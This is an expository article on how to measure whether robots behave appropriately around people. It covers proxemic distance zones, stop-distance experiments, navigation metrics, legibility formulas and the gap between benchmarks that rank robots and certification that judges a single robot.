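# Measuring whether a robot behaves appropriately around people: proxemics, social-navigation benchmarks and certification

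## What a test of a robot's social conduct measures

A robot's social conduct is the way its movement, timing and speech affect the people around it, apart from whether it finishes its task or injures anyone. Most of the research comes from social navigation, the study of how a robot can move to a goal among people in a way they find safe, comfortable and understandable. Researchers record how close robots come to people, drawing on proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. They also watch people's responses and collect ratings. So far they have used the results mainly to compare robots or control programs, whereas a certifier has to decide whether to accept a single robot.

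Suppose a household robot is carrying a basket of laundry down a narrow hallway while a resident walks toward it. The robot stays in the middle until it is a metre from her, then swerves, and she flattens herself against the wall. It leaves the basket in the right bedroom, comes back, and announces that the laundry is done while she is on the phone. Records of task completion and accidents would show no problem, because the robot delivered the clothes and touched no one, but most people would call it rude.

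Families in *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) encountered the spoken part of this problem while living with a talking robot that gave reminders. One reminder meant for a mother reached her daughter instead. Another participant recalled that the robot would come over during family arguments and try to lighten the mood with a joke. The researchers describe that exchange as awkward but funny, so it is unclear whether a tester should mark it as a fault.

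### Task, injury and conduct

Robot navigation research began by counting successes, such as arrivals at the goal or kilometres without incident. It then added measures of efficiency, and only later measures of how the robot affects others, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025), a widely cited paper that grew out of a 2022 symposium.

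Many recent tests of household and workplace robots still measure little more than whether the robot completes its task and avoids injuring anyone. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 10,000 demonstrations of a two-armed robot working with a person present. It scores each step of a task on three yes-or-no questions: did the robot handle the object correctly, did it keep to the agreed order and timing with its human partner, and did it avoid colliding with the person or with anything the person held? A trial succeeds only if every step passes all three. Robots trained on recordings without people did worse at the shared tasks, especially when they had to give way, so skill at a task does not by itself make a robot considerate of people. The safety question covers only collisions, so an arm that stops a centimetre from someone's face passes it.

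The gap is wider for speech. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots that work with a home's connected devices, checks whether the robot alerted the right recipient. A check of this kind would pass the laundry robot's announcement. The paper acknowledges that it does not evaluate the quality of the communication or residents' privacy preferences.

Physical injury has its own rules, including ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, but it overlaps with social conduct. Francis and colleagues count it as a safety matter when a robot's behaviour leads people to injure themselves. For example, a resident who jumps back from a swerving robot and falls has been injured because of the robot's poor social conduct. They also note that safety has a psychological side, which they place nearer to comfort. For testing, it makes sense to divide the two by effect,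 treating the fall as a safety matter and the fright as a matter of social conduct, even when nobody falls.

### Eight principles

Francis and colleagues define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced". This definition is too broad to test directly, so they break it into eight principles. The middle column below gives their wording, and the last column shows how each principle applies to the laundry robot.

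| Principle | Wording | In the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Protect humans, other robots, and their environments" | No collision with the resident, no gouge in the wall |
| Comfort | "Do not create annoyance or stress" | A steady approach that leaves her room |
| Legibility | "Behave so goals can be understood" | She can tell early which side the robot will take |
| Politeness | "Be respectful and considerate" | It does not cut her off, and it lets her finish her call |
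| Social competency | "Comply with social norms" | It passes on the side that people in that country use |
| Understanding other agents | "Predict and accommodate the behavior of other agents" | It slows because she is about to turn into a doorway |
| Proactivity | "Taking the initiative to prevent and resolve issues" | When both have stopped, it backs up and offers her the way |
| Contextual appropriateness | "Behave properly in the current context" | It announces nothing aloud while a baby is asleep |

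Francis and colleagues treat the first seven principles as goals that a robot pursues alongside its task, and the eighth, context, as what sets their relative weight. In their example, politeness matters less than arriving when a hospital robot is rushing an emergency drug to a doctor. The principles also overlap. A robot that says "on your left" becomes both easier to read and more polite, so a tester who scored the eight principles separately and added up the scores would count some behaviour twice. Francis and colleagues call the best way to weight the principles an open question.

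Whether a robot's distance from people is appropriate depends on context, including the width of the hallway. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot 65 centimetres wide and took 1.6 metres as the minimum width of an apartment corridor with homes on both sides. Even with the robot against one wall, less than a metre remains. Francis and colleagues illustrate "personal" distance with a radius of 1.2 metres, so by that measure no robot of this size could pass anyone in such a corridor without intruding. In their illustration of a narrow corridor, the robot still goes through, and politely calls out.

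### Three sources of evidence

A computed metric is a number calculated by a formula from recorded positions and speeds. For the laundry robot, it might be the smallest gap to the resident, or the time left before the two would have collided if both had kept going straight. Such metrics are easy to compute, and two laboratories with the same recording and settings will get the same value. But they don't measure whether the resident minded. A gap of 60 centimetres may be considerate in a tight hallway and intrusive in an empty lobby, yet the metric is the same in both places. Francis and colleagues point out that standardized metrics also leave out sound, including speech, and visual signals, which makes robots that can give these signals look less socially capable than they are. *Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven computed metrics with people's survey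 answers and found that the metrics matched some parts of human judgement and missed others.

The resident's own behaviour is also evidence. She may slow down, step aside or go back into the room she came from, and a sensor can record her heart rate. People do much of this without noticing, so it does not depend on the wording of a questionnaire. But it can be hard to interpret, since she might step aside out of alarm or out of the ordinary courtesy she would show a neighbour. People also adapt to a robot as they get used to it. Some participants at the symposium described robots that had a good record of avoiding collisions around their developers and then ran into visitors. The developers had probably learned to keep out of the robots' way without realising it, which accounted for part of the good record.

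The most direct way to learn whether people feel comfortable around a robot is to ask them. For that reason, some researchers treat human ratings as the gold standard, provided that the questionnaire has been validated. Collecting ratings takes time and money, though, and small studies can give results that vary widely and do not replicate. Ratings also depend on who gives them. Symposium participants reported that people new to robots forgave fewer errors than robot researchers, who in turn forgave fewer than the staff who looked after the machines every day. A manufacturer that asked its own engineers to rate the laundry robot would probably get lenient answers. Whether the rater was physically present matters too. Trepella and colleagues showed people animated views from above, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the experience of sharing a space with the robot.

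Ratings and behaviour can part ways over the same encounter. In the hallway study by Shiba and colleagues, 42 people walked one at a time through a mock-up corridor towards the delivery robot. It did one of four things:

- kept its speed and avoided them at short range;
- stopped when it was within 1.2 metres;
- slowed down at that same distance;
- moved from the middle of the corridor to the side while they were still eight metres away.

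On seven-point scales, participants rated the early move safer (5.15 on average) and smoother (5.49) than all three alternatives. They rated it more polite (5.43) than slowing or keeping speed, but not significantly more polite than stopping. The early move saved no time when measured against each person's normal walking speed, though some participants felt that it did. One explained that when the robot moves away, "I can just keep going".

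Both results are valid because walking time measures delay and reveals little about ease. Timing alone would have shown no advantage in the early move, and a tester relying only on interviews might have wrongly concluded that it saved time. The participants were all company employees, which is a reason to be cautious about the averages but less of a reason to doubt that the measures diverged, since the same people supplied both.

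At a blind corner, the ratings were little use for comparing the robot's behaviours, because many participants barely noticed any difference between them. One understood what had varied only after seeing a diagram. The differences may not have mattered there. Or perhaps one brief pass is too little to judge by, and a resident who met the robot at that corner every morning would form an opinion.

### Validity, reliability and measurement invariance

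Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality its users take it to measure. A bathroom scale may measure weight very well, but its reading is not a valid measure of fitness. Reliability is the degree to which a score repeats across raters, occasions and test sites. A scale that shows 70 kilograms, then 74, then 68 within a minute is too unreliable to track a diet.

A test has measurement invariance if the same score means the same thing in different groups of people. Ratings of robots could lack it. Suppose residents in one country give 5 out of 7 to a robot they can just tolerate, while residents in another give 5 only to a robot they like. A shared pass mark of 5 would then allow different conduct in the two countries.

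High reliability is easier to demonstrate than validity, and readers can mistake it for validity. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a household in which a robot controlled by an AI model talks to residents and does chores. Where simple checks of the robot's actions are not enough, a language model judges its replies against a written list of requirements. A second run of this judge on 273 episodes reproduced every original outcome. On a sample of individual requirements, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators about 90 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

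These figures indicate good reliability. But the judge and the annotators applied the same requirements, which another language model had drafted and human reviewers had checked. Their agreement does not establish validity, meaning whether the requirements describe what real residents want. If the requirements for the laundry episode included promptly reporting that the task was finished, every scorer could agree that the robot had done so, even though the report would annoy the resident on the phone.

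### Ranking robots and judging one robot

Educators distinguished ranking people from judging them against a standard long before roboticists did. James Popham's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' organisation ASCD, traces the distinction to the psychologist Robert Glaser. During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each with earlier trainees, which suited a service with few places and many applicants. He later worked on teaching methods so effective that nearly every student scored near the top, and comparing students was no longer informative. In 1963 he proposed judging each student against a described body of skill or knowledge instead.

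Popham's example is a spelling test drawn from 250 hard words. A pupil who gets 90 per cent right may be at the 98th percentile in one class and the 30th in another, but in either class the pupil can spell about nine-tenths of the list. Popham adds that the test itself belongs to neither kind, because the same score can support a claim about the pupil's rank in a class or about how much of the list the pupil can spell.

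Social-navigation benchmarks mostly serve the first kind of claim. Francis and colleagues want common benchmarks so that researchers can compare algorithms fairly, and they describe public challenges that rank entries. Benchmarks only partly achieve this purpose. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) warns that evaluation is not yet standardized and that researchers can adjust it to support the conclusions they want.

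Some scores only rank a robot's runs against one another. Trepella and colleagues recorded three runs of each encounter and, for every computed metric, gave the best of the three a score of 1. That is reasonable for finding out which metrics match human opinion. But if all three runs had crowded the pedestrian, the least bad would still have scored 1, so that score alone would not help a certifier decide whether to allow the robot into a home.

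Scoring each episode as pass or fail does not by itself solve this. Kim and colleagues score every episode this way and use the success rates to compare models and find their weak points. For emotional support, the judge rates the robot's reply on a seven-point scale, and the researchers count 5 or more as a pass so that they can compare the result with those for other skills. The threshold is not based on evidence that people are content with a 5 and unhappy with a 4. A robot might also rank first while failing one episode in five, which a household would still have to live with.

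To judge the laundry robot against a fixed criterion, a certifier would need a description of the conduct being tested (which hallways, which residents, what hours of the day) and a defensible minimum level of performance. Popham insists on the description because a cut-off score means little until people know what it measures. Robotics has many formulas that could go into such a description, but very few performance levels that anyone has defended. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, Francis and colleagues suggest some twenty metrics, from collisions to the minimum distance from a person, but caution that what counts as a good value for many of them depends heavily on the task, the setting and the parameters chosen.

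## Personal space

Roboticists borrowed many of their figures for a proper distance from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who coined the word "proxemics" and studied how people use space when they talk to each other. His book *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) divides the space around a person into four zones.

| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 18 inches (45 cm) | Embracing, comforting, whispering |
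| Personal | 1.5 to 4 feet (0.45 to 1.2 m) | Talking with friends and family |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet (1.2 to 3.7 m) | Dealing with acquaintances and strangers |
| Public | Beyond 12 feet (3.7 m) | Speaking to a group |

Hall first used changes in the voice to distinguish distances between people. He talked to the linguist George Trager from different distances while Trager stood still, and whenever both men agreed that Hall's voice had shifted, they measured the distance and wrote a description. This gave them eight distances, which Hall reduced to four after watching people in social situations.

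Edward T. Hall based his descriptions of the distance zones on observations and interviews with healthy middle-class adults, mainly from the northeastern seaboard of the United States, many of them in business or the professions. He called the descriptions a first approximation and warned that they did not represent the behaviour of Americans in general, let alone people elsewhere. He also expected noise or dim light to bring people closer together.

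Hall based the borders of his zones on the senses. Intimate space begins roughly where one person can feel another's body heat, and closer in, people smell each other's breath and see faces blur. Most robots give off no breath or body heat, so it isn't obvious why the 45-centimetre border of intimate space should matter with them. Hall also argued that people sense distance by what they can do in it. This idea applies better to robots, because a robot with arms can grasp a person in the near part of the personal zone, just as another person can.

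### Stopping an approaching robot

Researchers can use the stop-distance method to measure how close is too close. A robot starts a few metres away and approaches at a steady speed until the participant stops it, and the experimenter records the remaining distance. In *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021) list direct input devices as a separate way of measuring how safe people feel near robots. A stop button is one such device, though pressing it is also observable behaviour.

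*CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) used the method with a walking humanoid 1.18 metres tall. The robot walked straight towards each of 41 seated participants from 3.5 metres away, at 0.4 metres per second. Participants had to click a mouse when it reached the closest distance they still found comfortable. Each person did this eight times, with the robot's arms in four positions and in two rooms, one 2.5 metres wide and the other 5 metres.

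The result depends on how participants are instructed and when the distance is measured. Someone told to stop the robot when it became unbearable would presumably wait longer than someone told to stop it at the edge of comfort. At this speed, the robot also moves 20 centimetres closer during a reaction delay of half a second. Gao and colleagues recorded the distance after the robot had stopped completely, so their figures include both the delay and the braking. A faster robot would come closer before it stopped, even if participants clicked when it was at the same distance.

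The method also draws attention to distance, which people normally regulate without thinking. Hecht and colleagues (2019) describe an indirect alternative. Participants walked up to a virtual figure to read and remember the name on its shirt, and the experimenters took the shortest distance as the edge of personal space. Participants didn't have to think about personal space, although the size of the lettering could also have affected how close they went. *Come Closer* (2023) likewise used the shortest distance that people kept from a robot receptionist. An average would have been misleading because visitors also stood at a kiosk beside the robot for varying lengths of time.

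### What changes the distance

Gao and colleagues' humanoid ended up an average of 62 centimetres from the participant in the narrow room and 66 in the wide one when its arms were down. When its arms were stretched 45 centimetres forward, the average was 98 centimetres in both rooms. These distances were measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the participant's chair, so the shorter ones cannot have left much room in front of the participant's knees.

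Participants stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimetres farther away when its arms were outstretched. Its hands reached 45 centimetres further forward in that posture, so the hands ended up 9 to 14 centimetres closer to participants than the robot's chest had been with the arms down. Even at the distances they had chosen, participants rated their comfort at only about 3 out of 7 with the arms out, compared with just over 4 with the arms down. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people were judging by the chest, the hands or the whole posture.

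The averages also don't show how much people differ. Gao and colleagues calculated the distance that would satisfy 80 per cent of stopping decisions for each posture: 88 centimetres with the robot's arms down and 147 with them out. With its arms out, a robot 110 centimetres away would be beyond the average stopping distance but still too close in about 36 per cent of cases. A certifier who wanted to protect most people would have to start from a figure like 147 centimetres rather than the mean.

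Room width had no detectable effect on where people stopped the robot, so measuring stopping distance alone would have missed a difference in how they felt. Of the 41 people, 36 said the robot's proximity made them feel more constrained in the narrow room, and comfort ratings there were slightly lower overall.

The effect of a robot's height is harder to isolate. *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and reports that people often want more space around taller or more humanlike robots. Its experiment used Ameca, a humanoid 187 centimetres tall with silicone skin on its face. The robot stood in place and chatted with 19 seated participants for three minutes at each of four distances. Average comfort was 8.3 out of 10 at two metres and 7.6 at half a metre. Distance had a significant effect overall, but no two distances differed significantly after correction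 for multiple comparisons.

Most participants were still fairly comfortable when the tall robot, Ameca, was half a metre away, close to the edge of Hall's intimate zone. But Ameca did not approach anyone. Each session also went from the farthest distance to the nearest, so participants had been talking to the robot for nine minutes by the time they sat half a metre away, and they may have relaxed. The experiment therefore does not establish how much room a tall robot should leave when it approaches someone.

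A robot's speed also affects how comfortable people are around it. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers each walk towards a wheeled robot five times in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. The robot moved at 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace, for half of the volunteers and at 2.8 for the other half. Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort rose steeply as the smallest distance between person and robot increased from around half a metre, then levelled off. A household robot would rarely go as fast as 2.8 metres per second, so these results are weak evidence of how much speed would affect comfort in homes. However, Jafari and colleagues also cite earlier experiments at lower speeds in which people wanted more room as the robot went faster.

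The evidence on approach direction is mixed. *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot* (2021) cites an experiment in which people preferred a robot to approach from the front rather than the side. For approaches by other people, Hecht and colleagues report that war veterans needed more space behind them, but healthy people in the same research did not. Gao and colleagues tested only frontal approaches. They drew a personal-space boundary around the whole robot but took the proportions for the sides and back from an earlier model, so a certifier should not treat those parts as measurements.

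A robot's gaze and manner can change how much distance people keep, even when its path stays the same. Jafari and colleagues cite an experiment by Xu and others in which walkers kept further away from a four-legged robot when it gazed at them. In *Come Closer*, people came within 0.99 metres of the receptionist when it had an introverted personality and within 1.36 metres when it was extroverted. Gao and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Takayama and Pantofaru in which distance depended on characteristics of the person as well as the robot. Familiarity also tends to shorten the distance.

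Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) reviewed and meta-analysed the earlier experiments in *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?* Pooling is useful when individual experiments have only a few dozen participants, but it cannot fill gaps in their reports, and Leichtmann and Nitsch had to obtain some information by email and estimate some from figures and text. A certifier also could not use a pooled average as a required distance, because it mixes different robots, postures and tasks. In *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues cite a review of the field that found a lack of research on context. They designed a preregistered experiment on two contextual factors, the size of the room and how much the person was trying to remember.

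### Distance metrics

Once a laboratory has recorded everyone's position, it can compute scores without asking anyone to press a button. In the table, d(t) is the distance from the robot to the nearest person at moment t, and N is the number of moments in the recording.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimum distance | Smallest value of d(t) |
| Average minimum distance | Sum of all d(t) ÷ N |
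| Share of time in a zone from a to b | Number of moments with a ≤ d(t) < b, ÷ N |
| Intrusion ratio at radius R | Number of moments with d(t) < R, ÷ N |
| Time to collision | Smallest τ ≥ 0 for which ‖x + vτ‖ = r₁ + r₂ |
| Social work | Sum over all moments of (F_people + F_walls + F_robot) |

The first four measures use distance alone. Trepella and colleagues computed the share of time spent in each of Hall's zones. They treated less time in the intimate and personal zones and more time in the social zone as better, so the score depends on where Hall drew the borders. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* instead checks for intrusions at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres to avoid relying on a single radius.

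Time to collision adds speed and direction. The formula treats the person and the robot as circles with radii r₁ and r₂. The position of one relative to the other is x, and their relative velocity is v. The result is the time until the circles would touch if neither changed speed or direction. Suppose the laundry robot and the resident are each half a metre wide and are moving straight towards each other, with their centres a metre apart. The gap between them is half a metre. If she walks at 1 metre per second and the robot moves at 0.5, they would touch in a third of a second. Of the six movement measures that Jafari and colleagues tested, the smallest projected time to collision was the most closely linked to comfort, though only moderately.

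The social work metric comes from the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár published in 1995 to describe how pedestrians move. The model treats pedestrians as if forces pulled them toward their destination and pushed them away from walls and other people. Software calculates these forces from positions and velocities rather than measuring them.

Trepella and colleagues calculate the robot's social work by adding three quantities at each moment. F_people is the strength of the force that people exert on the robot in the model, and F_walls is the strength of the force from walls and other obstacles. F_robot is the total strength of the forces that the robot exerts on all pedestrians within five metres. A higher total is meant to indicate more disturbance, but the wall term can raise the score in a narrow hallway even when nobody else is there, and a slow run can accumulate a larger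 total because it lasts longer. Dividing by time corrects for the length of the run but not for the effect of walls. The measure also matched people's ratings poorly.

### A hallway 1.2 metres wide

Suppose the laundry robot and the resident, each 0.5 metres wide, meet in a hallway 1.2 metres wide. If they pass right up against opposite walls, each one's centre is 0.25 metres from the wall, so their centres are 0.7 metres apart (1.2 − 0.25 − 0.25). Subtracting half of each body's width leaves a gap of 0.2 metres, which is the most room any robot of that width could give her while passing.

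The hallway pass falls in Hall's personal zone if the distance is measured from centre to centre, but in his intimate zone if it is measured as the gap between the two bodies. Researchers use both conventions. Gao and colleagues measured between centres, while Jafari and colleagues describe an experiment by Pacchierotti and others with passing distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres, which can only have been gaps. With the radii of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 metres, the pass would count as an intrusion at all three if the tester measured the gap, but only at 0.8 metres if the tester measured between centres. A standard that gives a distance therefore needs to specify the two points it is measured between.

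A fixed minimum distance of 1.2 metres is impossible to meet here, as in Shiba and colleagues' apartment corridor. It would require a hallway 1.7 metres wide if measured between centres, or 2.2 metres wide if measured as the gap between bodies. Two residents of the same width would also break the minimum every time they passed each other.

The intrusion ratio would also give a robot a worse score for giving way in this hallway. If the resident walks at 1 metre per second and the robot keeps moving at 0.5, their centres are within 1.2 metres of each other for about 1.3 seconds, or 13 per cent of a ten-second recording. If the robot stops against the wall to let her by, they take longer to pass each other, so this rises to almost 2 seconds, or nearly 20 per cent. A tester could also reduce the 13 per cent to about 2 per cent by recording for a full minute.

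Minimum distance is the same in both cases. Time to collision doesn't detect the tight pass, because two bodies on parallel lines 0.7 metres apart will never touch. It does detect a robot that stays in the middle of the hallway until the last moment, which minimum distance could miss if the robot and the person then squeezed past each other.

Distance still matters in a narrow hallway. In Pacchierotti's experiment, people were most comfortable with the 0.4-metre gap, and this hallway allows only half of that. The robot may do better to wait in a doorway until the resident has gone through. When that is impossible, the way it behaves can still help. Hall noticed that passengers on a crowded subway keep still, tense the muscles where they touch a stranger and avoid more than a passing glance, which makes being so close less intimate. A robot could do something similar by pulling in its arms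 and stopping against the wall, although Hall was observing people, and his observation does not establish that this would work for a robot.

A tester could compare the space the robot left with the most it could have left. The result again depends on whether the tester measures between centres or between bodies. If the robot stayed 10 centimetres from its wall, it would leave 0.6 of the possible 0.7 metres between centres, or 86 per cent, but only half the possible gap between its body and the resident's. The gap is closer to what she would notice.

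### Tasks that require closeness

Closeness counts as personal-space intrusion only if the robot's task does not require it. A robot has to come close to hand someone a cup, for example, and *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* makes the same point about deliveries. According to *A proxemics game between festival visitors and an industrial robot*, earlier research found that people let robots come closer during physical interaction than when the robots were just moving through the same room.

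Handovers are still a problem because the robot has to stretch out an arm, and people stopped Gao and colleagues' humanoid farthest away when its arms were out. The researchers used the stopping data to plan an approach in which the robot would come forward with its arms out, halt at 1.47 metres, lower its arms and continue to 1.10 metres. They estimated that about 8 per cent of people would have stopped it on that last stretch, compared with 36 per cent if it had kept its arms out. For a handover, this suggests approaching with the arms down and reaching only at the end. But nobody in the experiment saw an arm extend at close range, which could be startling.

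The object a robot is handing over also matters, since the robot could use the same reach to pass someone a towel or a kitchen knife. Oechsner and colleagues (2025) write that, to their knowledge, nobody had systematically studied how the object and the distance interact in robot handovers.

Distance scores are not a valid measure of appropriate behaviour when a robot helps someone out of a chair. The robot has to touch the person, so the minimum distance is zero and the intrusion ratio during the lift is 100 per cent. A robot that ignored a request for help and stayed across the room would score perfectly. Hall listed "comforting and protecting" among the uses of the closest part of the intimate zone, so such closeness is not a fault in his scheme either.

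When a robot helps a resident up from a chair, a tester can leave out the lift and score personal space only before and after it, but someone then has to decide when the lift began and ended. If the robot stood 40 centimetres from the chair for two minutes before the resident asked for help, those two minutes should count. During the lift, the tester would need to check other things, such as whether the robot waited for her agreement and let go when she was steady.

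Distance is also harder to interpret when a person is confined to bed. In *Come Closer*, distance gave some indication of people's preferences because they could move away. When a robot stops beside a bed, its program alone determines the distance, whether the resident called it over or wants it gone. Gao and colleagues' participants were seated too, but they held a button that stopped the robot.

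The experiments also leave out many of the people most likely to need a robot at the bedside. The oldest participant in the three experiments by Gao, Kushina and Jafari and their colleagues was 44. Kushina and colleagues seated participants on a high chair to bring them level with the standing robot, but it would stand over someone lying down. Until researchers test older people and people lying down, a certifier has little basis for setting a bedside distance. A certifier could more defensibly require a button or spoken command that lets the resident send the robot away, and measure how quickly and how far it retreats.

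## Legibility of movement

Legibility is how early and how confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from its movement. A robot can leave people plenty of room without making its goal clear. If a resident cannot tell which room a laundry robot is heading for, she has to stop and wait until it turns.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished legibility, which is how clearly a movement shows the robot's goal, from predictability, which is how well the movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Earlier roboticists tended to assume that a robot moving as expected would also make its goal clear. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrated the difference with handwriting. People try to write legibly for others, but a friend who opened their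 diary would expect the usual scrawl, which is predictable but hard to read.

### The two formulas

Both scores depend on a cost, C, which represents what the observer considers an efficient path. The cost can simply be the path's length. Dragan and Srinivasa used half the squared speed, added up over the journey, which also makes a straight line the cheapest path in open space. The predictability score is

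Predictability = exp(−C)

so the cheapest path is the most predictable, and the score falls quickly as the cost rises.

Legibility requires a model of how an observer guesses. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people compare the possible goals by asking how efficiently the robot's movement so far would bring it to each. If the robot started at S and is now at Q, the probability that the observer gives to a goal G is proportional to

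P(G) × exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G))

Here P(G) is the probability the observer gave the goal before the robot moved, V(S, G) is the cost of the best path from the start to the goal, and V(Q, G) is the cost of the best path from the robot's current position to the goal. The original formula also includes the cost of the path already travelled, which cancels out because it is the same for every goal. If cost is length in metres, and the robot has come 1 metre closer to the bedroom and 0.6 metres closer to the study, an observer who initially thought both equally likely would give the bedroom a probability of about 0.60.

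The legibility score averages these probabilities over the journey:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the robot's true goal, and f(t) is the weight given to each moment t. The usual choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the journey's duration, so the weight is greatest at the start and zero on arrival. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) still uses this version, with path length as the cost.

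### Two doorways

Suppose the laundry robot is crossing a landing towards two doors side by side, the bedroom on the left and the study on the right. It is going to the bedroom. It can drive straight there, which is 4 metres, or swing left at once and then curve back to the door, which is 4.6 metres. The probabilities below are made up and show how likely an observer thinks it is that the robot is going to the bedroom.

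| Point in the journey | Weight | Direct path | Early swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Halfway | 2 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

If we replace the integral with a weighted average over four moments, the direct path's legibility is (4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.65 + 1 × 0.90) ÷ 10 = 0.585. The same calculation gives 0.715 for the path that swings early. Most of the difference comes from the first half of the journey, when the direct path could still lead to either door.

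The ranking reverses for predictability. With length in metres as the cost, the direct path scores exp(−4), or 0.018, and the early swing exp(−4.6), or 0.010, so the swing is a little over half as predictable. If the tester had measured in feet, the same swing would be only about a seventh as predictable. The probabilities in the legibility score also depend on the scale of the cost, so a minimum value for either score would be meaningless unless the tester fixed the scale.

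The number and position of the doors also affect the score. With three equally likely doors, the observer initially gives the correct door a probability of one third instead of one half, which lowers the score before the robot has moved. Dragan and Srinivasa found that the direct path to the middle door is also the most legible one, because a swing to either side would suggest a different door, so a low score for that door may be the best any robot could get.

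### Asking people to guess

The formula is only a model of an observer, so researchers also have to test movement on people. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them slowed-down videos in which a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human whose head was out of the picture reached towards one of two objects that stood close together. Each of the three made a direct reach and one that bent away from the other object.

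In the legibility part, participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal and named it. Wrong answers scored zero, and earlier correct answers scored higher. The bent reach averaged 6.75 and the direct one 5.73, while random guessing at random times would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two reaches was statistically significant but small, with the type of reach accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

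A combined score like this can hide how viewers reached their answers. When the human made the bent reach, viewers usually guessed right but waited longer before answering, perhaps because they have firm expectations of how people move. A tester should therefore report the time to a correct guess and the share of correct guesses separately, and ask viewers how confident they were.

Other participants judged predictability by drawing the path they expected, watching the video and rating the match from 1 to 7. Direct reaches scored 0.8 points higher on average, but the result did not hold for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach and got five different explanations. One person thought its large hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time.

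This is a serious difficulty for the formulas, which require a single cost function to represent everyone's expectations. It may be less serious for a household robot on wheels, because people mostly expected the dot to travel in a straight line, and a wheeled base moves across a floor much as the dot does.

### Do the formulas predict the guesses?

Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, tested ten methods of scoring legibility, drawn from six papers, against people's guesses. Researchers had usually compared a path produced by their own method with one alternative. Wallkötter's team instead designed eight movements by hand, without using any of the methods, and filmed a robot arm performing them. They cut the videos at 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the movement and asked 640 people which of three objects the arm was reaching for. They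 then judged each method by how well its scores matched the share of correct answers.

Most correlations were only around 0.5 in size. Some had the wrong sign because those methods penalized longer paths, while people guessed better the more of the path they had seen. The same effect may have inflated the other methods' correlations, since any score that rises as the arm nears its target will correlate somewhat with people's accuracy. The one method that did much better used human guesses in its calculation, so a tester would still need to collect them.

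In a second experiment, 102 people watched a simulated arm, and the share of correct guesses changed with the viewing angle. Most of the formulas give a movement the same score from every angle. The formula from Dragan and colleagues also ranked the straighter of two movements as more legible, while people found the other one more legible. Two movements are too few to discredit a formula, and Wallkotter and colleagues did not tune any of the methods to their setting. Still, a certifier could not safely use one of these scores in place of a test with people, especially for a robot driving around a home, because Wallkotter and colleagues did not test any of the ten methods on such a robot.

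### Several people, each with a partial view

People at home rarely watch a robot's whole journey. A resident who comes out of the study when the laundry robot is halfway across the landing has missed its early swing, which the usual legibility formula weights most heavily.

*Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, 2022) replaced the weight on early moments with a weight on visibility. A moment counts fully if the robot is in the centre of the observer's view, less towards the edge, and not at all beyond 60 degrees to either side. Taylor and colleagues tested the idea with 300 people, who watched videos of a robot waiter from five seats at a restaurant table. As the robot moved, participants kept adjusting a slider to show whether they thought it was coming to their table or another.

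The slider allowed the researchers to measure more than the first correct guess:

- "clarity" is the average confidence in the right table over the whole path;
- the "envelope of readiness" is the final part of the path during which the observer is right without wavering;
- a "moment of confusion" is a return to being unsure after having made up one's mind.

The envelope of readiness is probably the most useful of these in a home, because it shows how much time a person has to get ready before the robot arrives.

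Paths designed for a particular seat helped people whose view was restricted. From the seat with the worst view, observers could see the robot 25 per cent of the time when it took the ordinary legible path to their table, and 43 per cent of the time when it took the personalised path. People with a nearly complete view gained little or nothing. Some personalised paths also caused more confusion. From one seat, the average number of moments of confusion per video rose from 0.38 to 0.81. Taylor and colleagues suspect that sharp turns caused this. A robot could be closer to the right table throughout but briefly point past it, and people seemed to go by its heading, which the formulas do not include, more than by its distance from the tables.

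A path that suits one person may be worse for someone sitting nearby, as Taylor and colleagues found at one of the two tables. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) calculate legibility separately for each observer from the part of the path that person can see, then add up the results, and they can give some observers more weight than others. But a sum can hide one person's low score. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have the same total as two scores of 0.6, so a tester who wants to protect every resident should also report the lowest score.

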